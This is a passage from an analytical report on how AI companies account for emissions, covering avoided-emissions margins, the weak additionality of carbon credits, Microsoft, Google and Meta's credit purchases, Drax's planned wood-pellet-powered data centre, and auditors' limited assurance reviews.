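An age limit like the American one would exclude the Pennsylvania dams that supply Google. Even if both reactors at the Susquehanna nuclear station met the financial test, the exception would cover only 400 of the 1,920 megawatts in Amazon's contract. The limit would also exclude many ordinary certificates. Langer and colleagues report that 83% of the certificates companies and suppliers used in Germany in 2017 came from generators more than 20 years old.

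### From a pass to a number of tonnes

If a solar farm passes the tests, someone still has to estimate how much carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. The answer depends on which other plants respond. The *operating margin* consists of existing plants that raise or lower their output straight away. The *build margin* consists of plants that developers build, or owners close, because of a lasting change in supply or demand. For a plant with no emissions of its own, the usual calculation is:

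Avoided emissions = G × [w × B + (1 − w) × O]

G is the plant's generation in megawatt-hours. O and B are the emission rates of the operating and build margins, in tonnes per megawatt-hour, and *w* is the weight given to the build margin, between 0 and 1.

In the GHG Protocol's example, a solar array first reduces a gas plant's output, saving about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Over the years it leads to the closure of a coal plant, saving about 0.91. The build margin can also be much lower than the operating margin if a new solar farm mainly displaces another one, as in Xu and colleagues' model. If nine tenths of the displaced generation would have been solar and the rest gas at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the build margin would be 0.04.

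For the solar farm in the data-centre example, which generates 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, the annual savings would be:

| Weight on the build margin | If a coal plant closes (tonnes) | If other solar farms go unbuilt (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318,000 | 318,000 |
| 0.25 | 437,000 | 247,000 |
| 0.5 | 556,000 | 176,000 |
| 1 | 795,000 | 35,000 |

Existing methods set the weight differently. The UN's mechanism uses 0.25 for wind and solar. The GHG Protocol's guidelines from 2005 divide the capacity that grid planners can rely on by the plant's average output, and cap the result at 1. The example farm averages 100 megawatts, so if planners can count on it for 50 megawatts at times of peak demand, the weight is 0.5. If demand peaks after dark, planners can't count on the farm at all, and the weight is zero.

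The guidelines also offer a default of 0.5 for solar when data are missing. One drafter suggested that this figure may have come from assuming that demand was not growing, which is a poor assumption for grids that are gaining data centres. Some respondents wanted the weight to shift towards the build margin as a project ages, because the grid takes time to adapt.

These calculations are easier to audit if they use past data. In the July results, 70% of those who answered accepted a build margin based on the plants most recently added to the grid, compared with 44% for models of future construction. But an average of recent additions ignores closures, so it would miss the coal plant in the GHG Protocol's example and can leave out the largest part of the saving.

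A company should also treat its own consumption consistently. If it used the operating margin for a permanent data centre and a weight of 0.5 for its solar farm, the first column of the table would give it a net saving of 238,000 tonnes, even though the data centre uses as much electricity as the solar farm generates. Some of that difference could be real, because the solar farm generates only by day, but a new data centre also influences what developers build. Many respondents rejected the drafters' proposed formula partly because it counted avoided emissions but not the emissions that consumption causes.

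The Center for Resource Solutions argues that a company can report the emissions its contracted plants avoid without testing additionality, and that only offset-like claims need the tests. Such a report makes sense as a description of the plants, since an old wind farm still keeps fossil plants from running. But if the wind farm would have operated anyway, the purchase avoided none of those emissions.

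### Stronger claims and stronger proof

Because of that distinction, many respondents proposed requiring more proof for stronger claims. A company that said it "procured clean electricity in this region" would need only light checks, such as the regulatory and timing tests. A company that said its purchases avoided a given number of tonnes of emissions would also need tests of finance, barriers, common practice or contract length. In one version, a buyer could claim to have caused a plant to be built if it provided perhaps 70–80% of the financing or signed a contract of at least ten years. Buyers that contributed less could make only a weaker claim. Supporters say this would spare small buyers the cost of proving effects they do not claim.

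Of the 78 people who answered the question, 55% wanted the strictness of the tests to depend on the claim. Opponents objected that companies could game a two-tier system and that their figures would no longer be comparable. A company could make a weaker claim, pass the easier tests and still give readers the impression that it had cut emissions. A few respondents would therefore ban words such as "impact" from the weaker claims.

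Meta's model cards show why a rule about wording might not be enough. The cards make the modest claim that Meta "matched" its electricity use with renewable energy, but they also put a zero in the emissions column, and a rule about wording would not cover a number. Readers would need the card to list the tests behind the zero to know what kind of claim it is.

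## Are carbon credits a firmer offset than renewable purchases?

Carbon credits are in principle a firmer offset than renewable energy certificates because, unlike certificates, they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without them. But the seller usually supplies that estimate, and most of the credits that researchers have examined did not represent a real tonne of emissions avoided or removed.

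### How a credit is calculated

For a project that reduces emissions, the calculation is roughly:

Credits = (baseline emissions − observed emissions) × (1 − leakage share) × (1 − reversal share)

*Leakage* is the part of a project's saving that is cancelled out by emissions that move elsewhere, as when a timber company that can't buy one owner's trees buys a neighbour's. *Reversal* is the release of stored carbon, for example in a forest fire. Programmes hold back a share of the credits as a reserve against reversals.

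Suppose that, under a forest owner's baseline, logging would release 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over some period. The owner logs less and releases only 20,000 tonnes, a reduction of 80,000. The programme deducts 20% for leakage, then 15% of the remainder as a reserve against reversal, which leaves 54,400 credits. In the table, the baseline and leakage share vary, while the forest, the logging and the 15% reserve stay the same.

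| Baseline emissions (tonnes) | Leakage share | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 54,400 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 20,400 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 13,600 |
| 50,000 | 80% | 5,100 |
| 20,000 | Any | 0 |

An auditor can measure the 20,000 tonnes, but the other inputs are judgements that determine whether the owner has 54,400 credits to sell or none.

The project's developer normally drafts the baseline, following a methodology approved by a registry, the organisation that issues and tracks the credits. Developers who use Verra, one of the main voluntary registries, can choose among approved methodologies or propose their own (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon credits*). An outside auditor then checks the project. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research on credits, points out that the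 developer hires this auditor, and that registries compete for business and earn fees on each credit they issue. Buyers have little reason to object, since a generous baseline makes credits cheaper.

Drax also pays its auditors, but they mostly check records of wood that exists, whereas auditors of carbon credits have to judge a forecast. Some have judged badly. Under Joint Implementation, a Kyoto Protocol crediting scheme, host countries could choose and pay the auditors. One firm audited the projects that produced 78% of the credits. In a random sample, 77% of the projects it approved had implausible additionality claims, compared with 12% for the other auditors.

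A baseline can also change behaviour. Some factories in the same scheme began producing more waste gases that warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, once they could sell credits for destroying them.

### What the AI companies have bought

Microsoft is by far the largest buyer of credits for removing carbon dioxide from the air. It accounted for more than three quarters of all publicly disclosed removal purchases as of April 2026, according to Facilities Dive. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) lists each contract signed between July 2023 and January 2026. The active contracts add up to 78.3 million tonnes, excluding a framework agreement for up to 18 million:

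| Type of removal | Million tonnes | Share | What would have happened without the credits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting and restoring trees | 32.9 | 42% | Would trees have grown on the land anyway? |
| BECCS (burning plant matter and storing the carbon) | 24.3 | 31% | Would the plant matter have kept its carbon? |
| Improved forest management | 7.8 | 10% | Would the owner have cut the trees? |
| Soil carbon | 5.5 | 7% | Would the farmer have changed methods anyway? |
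| Other storage of plant matter | 4.9 | 6% | Would the material have rotted? |
| Biochar (charcoal, often added to soil) | 1.6 | 2% | Would the material have rotted? |
| Direct air capture (machines that filter carbon dioxide from air) | 0.8 | 1% | Would anyone have run the machines? |
| Minerals that absorb carbon dioxide | 0.4 | 0.5% | Would anyone have treated or spread them? |

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) says that the company contracted more than 45 million tonnes of carbon removal in its 2025 financial year, for delivery over three decades. These contracts are promises of future delivery, and Microsoft notes that it sometimes ends or amends them when projects run into trouble. Spread evenly, the removals would be 1.5 million tonnes a year, about 7% of Microsoft's 2025 emissions of 20.3 million tonnes. That emissions figure accounts for electricity and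 fuel certificates but not carbon credits. Microsoft says it uses removals to address its past emissions and those that are hard to cut. It intends to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030.

Google has changed its position more sharply. From 2007 to 2022 it claimed to be carbon neutral based on credits, ESG Dive reports, but in 2023 it stopped deducting them from its emissions. It plans to resume deducting credits in 2030, using those for removals and for destroying "superpollutants", gases such as methane that trap much more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. It has contracted 1.38 million tonnes of removals. Of these, 200,000 tonnes are from Mombak, a company that replants degraded land in the Amazon (Spock, 2025, *Our new deal with Mombak*).

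Meta needs credits to reach net zero because electricity certificates can't cancel the emissions of its suppliers. Clancy reports that Meta's scope 3 emissions, which come largely from suppliers, are now more than 105% above their 2021 level. Meta has agreed to buy 676,000 credits through 2035 from EFM, a forestry company that also supplies Microsoft. Stone reports in *Meta inks contract for up to 3.9 million nature-based carbon removal credits* that a contract with the Brazilian forestry investor BTG Pactual covers 1.3 million credits at first and up to 3.9 million in all. Even the maximum of 4.6 million credits from both deals would cover less than five months of Meta's net emissions at the 2025 rate.

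### Paid to leave the trees standing

Credits for *improved forest management* are the closest to the pellet dispute. The term covers several practices, but a project typically earns credits because the owner cuts fewer trees than assumed in the baseline, or cuts them later. All 12 of Microsoft's contracts for these credits are in the United States. Microsoft contracted for 6.6 million of the 7.8 million tonnes in its 2025 financial year, when it also began buying these credits on long contracts.

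Microsoft classes the credits as removals, which is fair in that growing trees take carbon dioxide out of the air. But the trees would have done so without Microsoft's money if nobody had planned to cut them down. Whether the credits paid for any extra removal therefore depends on what the owner had planned to do with the trees.

A pellet seller's case depends on the same plans. If the owner would have felled the trees anyway, the pellet mill can describe its logs as a by-product of that felling. The seller of credits also wants to show this, because leaving the trees standing saves carbon only if the owner would otherwise have felled them.

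Suppose a forest has two identical halves, each holding carbon equal to 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owner cuts down the east half and sells the logs to a pellet mill, then sells an AI company 10,000 credits for leaving the west half standing. The owner says that without these two buyers, both halves would have been cut down. For simplicity, assume that felled wood soon releases its carbon whoever buys it, and ignore regrowth, the fuel that pellets displace, and the credit programme's deductions. The power station that burns the pellets counts its emissions from them as zero, and the AI company subtracts 10,000 tonnes from its own emissions.

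| What the owner would have felled without the two buyers | Extra emissions from the pellets (tonnes) | Emissions saved by the credits (tonnes) | Net change (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Only the east half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the west half | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Neither half | 10,000 | 0 | +10,000 |

The two buyers' accounts together show a saving of 10,000 tonnes in every row, but that figure is justified only in the first. In the third, the credits protected the west half, but the felling moved to the east half. An auditor who looked at only one half would miss this leakage. A surveyor could not tell the four cases apart, because the stumps and standing trees would be the same in each. Comparing the pellet mill's paperwork with the credit developer's would not help either, because both sellers want the same baseline and their documents would agree.

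The carbon-credit claim and the by-product claim would conflict if the credit documents named the pellet mill as the threat to the west half. If the owner would have felled those trees only to supply the mill, then pellet demand causes felling, and the east half's logs are harder to call a by-product. A developer can avoid this conflict by writing "commercial harvest" instead.

Buchholz and colleagues argue that most small owners around Drax's American mills would not have thinned their forests without a pellet buyer. If they are right, paying those owners through carbon credits not to thin would have saved little or no carbon before the mills opened. Once a mill was offering money for small logs, the same credits could have saved carbon by preventing thinning that the pellet trade would otherwise have caused.

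### What studies of American forests found

Improved forest management supplies a large majority of the credits in California's offset programme, and more than a third of all credits from American projects. California set standard baselines to try to keep developers from inventing their own, and based them partly on the average carbon stock of forests in the region. An owner whose forest holds more carbon than the average can earn credits for the difference.

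Some forests naturally hold more carbon than the regional average. If the average is 100 tonnes per hectare and a wet valley holds 150, its owner can sell credits for 50 tonnes per hectare without having planned to cut anything. Ruan and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme over-issued 29.4% of its forest credits by rewarding stocks above the regional average. The estimate covers only this flaw, so the other 70.6% could still include credits for trees that no one would have cut.

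Leakage makes a larger difference. California's programme assumes that 20% of the reduced harvest moves elsewhere, but Romm and colleagues report that published studies of American logging support 80% or more. Most of the projects also take credit for a large cut in harvesting in the first year, but deduct the leakage gradually over 100 years. One study estimated that leakage causes over-crediting by a factor of two to five. If that error compounds the 29.4%, 100 credits represent between 14 and 35 tonnes, without accounting for what the individual owners had planned.

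A high leakage rate is plausible because demand for timber doesn't fall when one owner stops selling, so the price rises a little and another owner cuts more. If owners respond strongly to prices, the argument that pellet demand encourages planting gets stronger, but felling elsewhere can also cancel more of the carbon saving credited for withholding timber.

Even a sound credit for delaying a harvest may offset emissions only temporarily. The trees may release their carbon later, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from a gas plant supplying a data centre stays in the air for centuries. Microsoft rates all its forestry credits "low" for durability, including those with contracts of 100 years or more, because the carbon could escape.

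### The wider record

The largest quantitative review that Romm and colleagues describe combined 65 studies covering 972 million tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued by 2024. It found that at least 812 million tonnes (84%) were unlikely to be real reductions. Wind power, improved forest management and projects to prevent deforestation accounted for 722 million of these. The reviewers considered the total a lower bound because they had not allowed for stored carbon later being released or for two parties counting the same saving.

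The ratio can't be applied to any particular credit, or with confidence to the four fifths of credits that the studies didn't cover. But other reviews point the same way. A 2016 analysis for the European Commission found that 85% of the projects it covered under the Clean Development Mechanism were unlikely to have delivered additional and accurately counted reductions, while only 2% were likely to have done so. (The Indian wind farms described earlier belonged to that scheme.)

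The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, asked the public for evidence in 2023. *Evidence Synthesis Report Part 1* (Borjigin-Wang, Benson and Patrizio, 2024) assessed 41 submissions on whether credits work. The more reliable submissions suggested that various types of credit did not work, while the less reliable ones were evenly divided. No submission identified the features that distinguish effective credits from the rest. The exercise left out removal credits that companies use to cancel their last remaining emissions, and respondents chose what to send, so it is a weaker guide than the review of 65 studies.

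Some kinds of project produce much more reliable credits than others. Cooking stoves that burn less wood are a common source of credits, and one large analysis found that developers had claimed more than nine times the real saving. Under the strictest methodology, which meters the fuel, they had claimed only 1.3 times the real saving. Romm and colleagues also think well of projects that capture landfill gas. Metered stoves and landfill gas projects are easier to assess than a forest protected from felling, because someone can meter the fuel or the gas.

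A 2024 study matched Chinese manufacturers' projects under the Clean Development Mechanism with data on the same firms' emissions. It concluded that regulators could approve the wrong projects even with nearly perfect monitoring, because the firms knew far more than regulators did about why they were investing.

### Better baselines, labels and discounts

Instead of relying on the developer's forecast, the programme can use measurements from plots outside the project as the baseline. It picks plots that resembled the project at the start and measures both every few years. Suppose the project and its matched plots each start with 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the developer forecasts that logging would reduce this to 80. Five years later the project holds 110 tonnes per hectare and the matched plots hold 106. The owner would earn credits for 30 tonnes of carbon per hectare under the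 forecast, but earns credits for 4 under the matched baseline.

Researchers have used such comparisons to test credits retrospectively. According to Ruan and colleagues, West and co-authors compared each of 12 projects to prevent deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon with similar places that had no project. Deforestation in the comparison areas was generally lower than the developers' baselines had assumed. A later study extended the method to 27 projects in six countries.

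Matched plots are a large improvement because the baseline changes with events. If the timber market collapses and nobody is logging, the baseline rises and the credits disappear. But the method has the same weaknesses as the matched study of pellet mills. Foresters can match two plots by tree species, age and distance to a sawmill, but not by what their owners intended. Owners who never meant to cut are likely to be the keenest to sell credits, since they give up nothing by promising not to log. Leakage can also distort the comparison. If the project pushes logging onto the matched plots and they end at 104 tonnes instead of 106, the credited saving rises from 4 tonnes to 6, although the project saved less.

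The reliability of a carbon credit's quality label depends on the methodology used to issue the credit. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry initiative, published principles for good credits in 2023 and has been approving or rejecting methodologies since. Two members of its expert panel, one of them a former co-chair, resigned in November 2024 because the council had endorsed forestry methodologies that they thought did too little about over-crediting, additionality and permanence. Buyers can use a label to rule out whole categories of credits, such as those from wind farms that no longer need them, but not to check whether a particular landowner in Maine had planned to log.

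Discounting means issuing less than one credit per tonne to allow for doubtful projects, on the assumption that nobody will know which ones are additional. Ruan and colleagues propose a simpler regime than the current additionality tests and compare the two by simulating the decisions of project developers and a regulator.

Suppose 100 projects each save one tonne, and 40 of them depend on credit income. Without a discount, the registry issues 100 credits for 40 additional tonnes. A discount to 0.4 credits per project corrects the total, but each project then earns 60% less at the same price per credit. If half of the 40 dependent projects give up, the remaining 80 projects receive 32 credits for 20 additional tonnes. The 60 that never needed the money stay, because even a small payment is profit for them. The discount works only if buyers pay enough more for each credit to keep the dependent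 projects going, which here would be two and a half times the old price.

Another suggestion is for companies to keep paying for forests but stop subtracting the credited tonnes from their reported emissions. A company would instead make a *contribution claim*, which says that it helped fund a forest. An auditor then needs to check the payment and how the project spent it, and an error in the baseline no longer makes the company's emissions look smaller. Romm and colleagues favour this for conservation and renewable energy, although they doubt whether companies will pay as much without a deduction.

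### Removing carbon instead

They would concentrate offsetting on lasting carbon removals. A machine that filters carbon dioxide from the air and pumps it underground has little other use, so almost nobody would pay to run it without credits or subsidies. The baseline is therefore close to zero, and the developer has little room to exaggerate it. Additionality can still be in doubt, because a plant that could cover its costs from tax credits might not need Microsoft's money as well. An auditor could examine that using the plant's accounts.

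A credit sold as a removal may not be additional, because trees might have returned to a field whether or not a company paid for planting. Researchers found a significant risk that most forest regeneration projects in Australia were earning credits for growth that would have happened anyway. About 59% of Microsoft's contracted tonnes come from trees and soil, which the company rates as low in durability.

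Errors in underground storage are mostly errors of measurement. At Norway's Sleipner gas field, the oldest and largest offshore storage site, faulty equipment inflated the reported amount of stored carbon dioxide by about 30% between 2017 and 2021. In the United States, a Treasury inspector found in 2020 that companies claiming 87% of nearly $900 million in storage tax credits had not followed the rules on monitoring plans. Inspectors can detect these serious failures with instruments and documents, but they cannot measure what a landowner would have done without carbon credits.

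The difficulty is limited supply. Microsoft's contracts for direct air capture total 820,000 tonnes, some of it to be delivered over ten years. The company emits that much in about 15 days at its 2025 rate.

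## What happens when the data centre itself runs on wood pellets?

Drax plans to host an AI data centre beside its power station in North Yorkshire and, in later phases, to run it on wood pellets. Because emissions from burning wood are counted as zero, emissions from the computing would then be counted as zero too. If Drax also captured the carbon dioxide from the wood, the data centre's owners could describe its electricity as carbon-negative.

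### From growth zone to private partnership

In June 2025, regional politicians bid for the site to become an AI Growth Zone, a status that gives data-centre developers better access to power and help with planning. In the York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority's *York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone*, the mayor, David Skaith, promised "a pathway to the world's first carbon-negative data centre". The promise depended on BECCS, which Drax had proposed in 2019 but not built. The environmental think tank Green Alliance (2025) called BECCS at Drax "little more than an aspiration".

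The government rejected the bid. According to Harrison-Broninski, the news came out in a letter that the University of York, a partner in the bid, sent to student campaigners in August 2026. Drax had already started on a plan that did not need the zone. Place Yorkshire's *Drax unveils data centre ambitions* describes the plan's first version, from December 2025, as a 100-megawatt data centre that could open by 2027 and grow beyond 1 gigawatt from 2031.

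On 3 November 2026, Drax announced a partnership with the investment company Brookfield and Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, Radiant. The capacities and dates below come from Drax's *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*. The information about electricity sources comes from Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026).

| Phase | Capacity | Timing | Electricity |
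|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 megawatts | From early 2028 | Public grid |
| 2 | Another 500 megawatts | 2028–2031 | Drax's own generators, under a long-term contract |
| 3 | Enough to take the total past 1 gigawatt | After 2031 | Drax's own generators |

Brookfield estimates that the whole project could cost more than £20 billion, including chips, with £2.5 billion for the first phase. The partners have not named a tenant for that phase. They still need planning permission and clearance from regulators and the grid operator, and each partner must also decide whether to invest.

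The second phase also needs the government's consent. Stan (2026) explains in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* that Drax's next subsidy contract lets it ask to send up to 500 megawatts to a data centre. The government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company, which manages such contracts, would weigh value for consumers, energy security and sustainability.

### How the accounts would look

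In the first phase, pellets would affect the accounts only through certificates. A steady load of 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, the same as the data centre in the earlier example. At 146 kilograms per megawatt-hour, the 2025 target for the British grid, location-based emissions would be about 128,000 tonnes. The operator could report zero market-based emissions if it bought certificates for Drax's generation.

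The second phase would add another 500 megawatts, which would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year at full load. At Ember's average for Drax's chimney emissions, generating that electricity would release 4.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the 13 tonnes per gigawatt-hour that Drax reports, it would release 57,000 tonnes. The operator could use Drax's rate without buying separate certificates, because the electricity would come directly from the station, unless Drax sold certificates for the same output to somebody else.

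The GHG Protocol's proposed rules on hourly matching and deliverability would not change this result. A wood-burning power station next to the data centre can generate at night and needs no long-distance power line, so it would meet both rules more easily than a solar farm.

National accounts would not show the emissions from the wood either. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* cites a government analysis in which 11.2 gigawatts of AI computing cause at most 0.142 million tonnes of emissions by 2035. The second phase at Drax would release 29 times as much from the chimney, but the government could still leave its forecast unchanged.

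Suppose Drax later installed equipment that captured 90% of the carbon dioxide and used 27.5% of the station's output. To keep supplying 500 megawatts, it would have to burn 38% more wood, which would produce 5.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. About 5.1 million would go underground and 0.6 million would escape. In the accounts, the escaped carbon dioxide would count as zero and the stored carbon dioxide could count as a removal. A less efficient station would have a larger reported removal for the same electricity because it would burn more wood.

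Only one party could properly use that negative figure. If Drax sold the stored tonnes as carbon credits, the data centre could not also subtract them from its own emissions. Countries might also dispute which of them can count the saving. *'Negative emissions' from Drax may be at risk* (Ambrose, 2024) reports a warning from the campaign group Biofuelwatch that new rules could credit it to the United States, where most of the trees grow, rather than Britain.

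### What would happen without the data centre?

The accounts leave out three counterfactuals: what would have happened to the trees, whether the power station would have kept running, and what its other customers would use instead. These are connected because, for each megawatt-hour the data centre takes, either Drax burns wood it would not otherwise have burned, or somebody else loses electricity that Drax would have sold them.

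The answer may change in March 2031, when the subsidy contract ends. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, told Bloomberg that the second and third phases would secure the station's future for "another 50 years". Nexithon Technologies reports that JPMorgan analysts also thought the deal could raise expectations of the station running beyond 2031. Public support of about £2 million a day will roughly halve from 2027, according to a Guardian report cited in *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026). This is reasonable evidence that a data-centre contract could keep the station open, although Gardiner was promoting the deal and a future government could offer another subsidy.

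A contract that prevents a dam or nuclear reactor from closing is good evidence of additionality. If a data-centre tenant's contract kept Drax open, it would also cause more wood to be burned, so a tenant that claimed to have saved the station's output would also have to accept responsibility for the effects of the harvest that supplies it.

At its 2025 rate of pellets burned per unit of electricity, Drax would need about 2.2 million tonnes a year to supply 500 megawatts. Biofuelwatch's *Drax report 2026* (2026) estimates that the subsidised generation will use about 3.2 million tonnes, and adds that the contract does not limit how much wood Drax can burn. Together they would use about 5.4 million tonnes, less than the 7.5 million that Drax burned in 2025. Whether the data centre increases pellet demand therefore depends on the baseline, because demand would be lower than it is today but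 higher than if Drax generated only the subsidised amount.

Campaigners count the emissions from supplying a data centre as additional, but they are additional only if Drax would not otherwise have burned the wood to sell the same electricity to the grid. Byline Times' *Keir Starmer’s Government Allows UK’s Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) compares 6.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the new subsidy contract with about 11 million if Drax also supplies a data centre. The difference fits a supply of about 500 megawatts, half the gigawatt the article discusses. Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, a campaign page, cites an NRDC estimate that the gigawatt version would burn 4.9 million tonnes of wood and release an additional 8.6 million tonnes of "carbon", which must mean carbon dioxide. Ember's emission rate gives a similar figure of 8.2 million tonnes.

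If Drax would otherwise have sold the electricity to the grid, the data centre causes no extra harvest, but other customers need electricity from another source. Carbon Brief warns that data centres could prolong the use of gas power if clean electricity supply does not grow fast enough. The table shows the first-year effect of supplying a data centre with 500 megawatts, compared with having no data centre. It uses 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour for gas. For supply-chain emissions, it uses Buchholz and Pritchard's ratio for the fossil fuel used to make and ship pellets. It leaves out wood burned in the dryers.

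| Without the data centre | Change in emissions (million tonnes) | Reported by the data centre (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drax sells the electricity to the grid, and gas stations run less | +2.1 | 0.06 |
| Drax does not generate it, and sawmills burn the wood as waste | +0.6 | 0.06 |
| Drax does not generate it, and the trees stay standing | +4.7 | 0.06 |

In the last case, the excess would shrink if the forest regrew. If the tenant would otherwise have built a data centre on another site, the right comparison would be with the likely electricity supply there, since that data centre would also cause emissions.

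A data centre's steady demand also weakens IEA Bioenergy's argument that power stations can save wood for times when the wind drops. The new subsidy contract encourages Drax to run this way, but a contract for constant supply would have the station burn wood on windy nights too, when the extra electricity would displace little fossil generation.

It is also uncertain who would check the wood. Byline Times argues that the data-centre plan avoids the sustainability standards attached to the subsidy. Ministers could make those standards a condition of their consent before 2031, but the subsidy contract will not cover later years. Under current rules, the station could then burn wood that failed the subsidy checks and still report zero emissions from it.

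### Would capturing the carbon solve the problem?

Buchholz and Pritchard tested whether carbon capture would make Drax's American pellets benefit the climate. They reused the earlier simulation of extra thinning around Drax's three mills in Louisiana and Mississippi, and added capture at the power station from 2030. In the baseline, there is no pellet demand, and the rest of the British grid supplies the electricity, with emissions of 146 kilograms per megawatt-hour. The capture equipment works as in the example above, and Drax buys more pellets from the same region to keep its output constant.

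With capture, the pellets did not reach parity until about 2053. The earlier study, which did not include capture, found no benefit before 2059. Capture makes such a small difference because thinning removes carbon from the forest immediately and then reduces how much the remaining stand absorbs, and equipment at the chimney cannot recover that lost growth.

| Assumption | Parity |
|---|---|
| Main case | About 2053 |
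| Equipment captures less than 79% | Not before 2058 |
| Drax buys no extra pellets, and the grid replaces the lost output | About 2052 |
| Displaced electricity emits 336 kilograms per megawatt-hour | 2046 |

Buchholz and Pritchard deliberately chose several assumptions that favour BECCS: all four generating units have capture by 2030, no stored carbon dioxide leaks, and the grid never becomes cleaner than its 2025 target. They cite an estimate that the real capture rate might be about 76%. But they compare pellets with average grid electricity, whereas a station that ran only when wind and solar output was low would mostly displace gas. The simulation also leaves out any planting in response to higher wood prices. Buchholz and Pritchard note that Cabiyo and co-authors, who did model market responses in a similar 2025 study of the American South, also doubted that stable or rising forest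 carbon was a sufficient test.

A rough calculation suggests that the station would make up for the forest's lost carbon by about 2040, rather than 2053. On the estimate given earlier, extra thinning for the three mills leaves the forest with about 6 million tonnes less carbon, equal to 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the study, the station captures 2.14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from these mills' pellets, which would make up that loss in about ten years. Supply-chain emissions and savings from displaced electricity roughly cancel out. The calculation ignores the slower growth of thinned stands, so the 2053 date probably depends heavily on how the simulation handles that growth.

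The paper also gives a cumulative difference of 1,148 million tonnes between the two scenarios. This figure makes sense only as a sum of each year's excess, in tonne-years, so a tonne that stays in the air for 20 years counts 20 times. Readers could mistake it for extra emissions, but those would amount to more than seven times the carbon stored in the whole sourcing forest in 2021.

Buchholz and Pritchard submitted the manuscript to the journal *Climate Policy*. *Drax pushes back on findings that BECCS system will increase UK emissions* (Doneva, 2024) reports that Drax had disputed research with the same 2053 result in November 2024. The three mills supply only a fraction of Drax's pellets, so the 2053 date does not apply to the whole station. It is most relevant to any other supply that depends on extra cutting.

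### Selling the stored carbon

Technology companies already buy credits for BECCS, which makes up nearly a third of Microsoft's active removal contracts. The contract totals do not show which fuel each plant will burn, which largely determines whether a credit represents a real removal.

Suppose again that wood holds carbon equal to 1 tonne of carbon dioxide. A station captures 0.9 tonnes, and the supply chain emits 0.1. If the credit programme counts emissions from the wood as zero, it issues 0.8 credits. The table shows how much carbon dioxide the project has actually kept out of the air, excluding any savings from the electricity.

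| What would have happened to the wood | Credits | Net removal at once (tonnes) | Net removal after 20 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned as waste | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rotted, half-life 5 years | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.74 |
| Stayed in a standing tree | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.13 |

A programme could limit credits to wastes and residues, but its auditors would then have the same difficulty with those categories as pellet auditors.

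Booth (2026), in *Should EU citizens pay to prop up Drax*, rejects the idea of carbon removals from forest wood, arguing that burying carbon that trees absorbed decades ago takes nothing new out of the air. This objection is strong when the trees would have stayed standing, but it is too broad for waste that would otherwise have burned, because storing that waste's carbon leaves less in the air.

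Booth also describes a possible source of income for Drax. A proposed revision of the EU's emissions trading law would use money from 250 million extra permits to buy permanent carbon removals, and Britain and the EU plan to link their trading schemes. Booth estimates that, at a permit price of about €86, Drax could be eligible for about €1.2 billion a year if it stored all its carbon dioxide.

Drax has no firm date for carbon capture. Gardiner said in December 2025 that the project needed government support and a regional network to transport and store carbon dioxide. Byline Times reports that Drax, in its later annual results, effectively ended further investment in BECCS in favour of batteries and the data centre. Booth notes that the company still talks of a large carbon-negative data centre in the longer term. The energy department told Byline Times that it had made no final decisions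 on large BECCS projects. On the present timetable, the second phase would start with no carbon capture at the station.

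## How would an audit of an AI company's offset claim proceed?

Accountants already review the emissions that the largest AI companies report each year. Ernst & Young signed its review of Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 22 June 2026, and Deloitte signed its review of Microsoft on 9 July. Both firms gave limited assurance under the American standards AT-C 105 and AT-C 210. Neither firm set out to test whether the companies' purchases had caused anyone to build a power plant.

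### What the accountants checked

Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's emissions in all three scopes, its energy and water use, and its claim to procure 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. It judged that claim against a method Alphabet had designed. Google used 43.6 million megawatt-hours in 2025, 97% of them in data centres. It counted 33.0 million megawatt-hours from its contracts and 10.6 million from renewable power already in local grids, so almost a quarter of the 100% is electricity that Google took no specific action to obtain. Another table in the same schedule allocates renewable electricity by region, and there the renewable share is 83% of Google's consumption worldwide and only 15% in Asia Pacific.

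Google also makes claims about counterfactuals, but Ernst & Young's review expressed no conclusion on them. The trade site PPC Land reports Google's estimate that efficient hardware and software, together with clean energy purchases, avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Google says its footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. In its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), Google says it estimated the saving from each initiative and added them up. Google also says it signed agreements for over 12 gigawatts of "net-new clean energy" during the year.

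Deloitte's review of Microsoft covers the company's main tables for the 2025 financial year, but not its targets, its progress towards them or the electricity use of individual data centres. Deloitte reviewed earlier years' figures at the time, but not Microsoft's later revisions to them. The main tables include a figure of 100% for "direct renewable electricity" which, as at Google, counts renewable power from local grids. Microsoft's purchases matched only 93% of its consumption.

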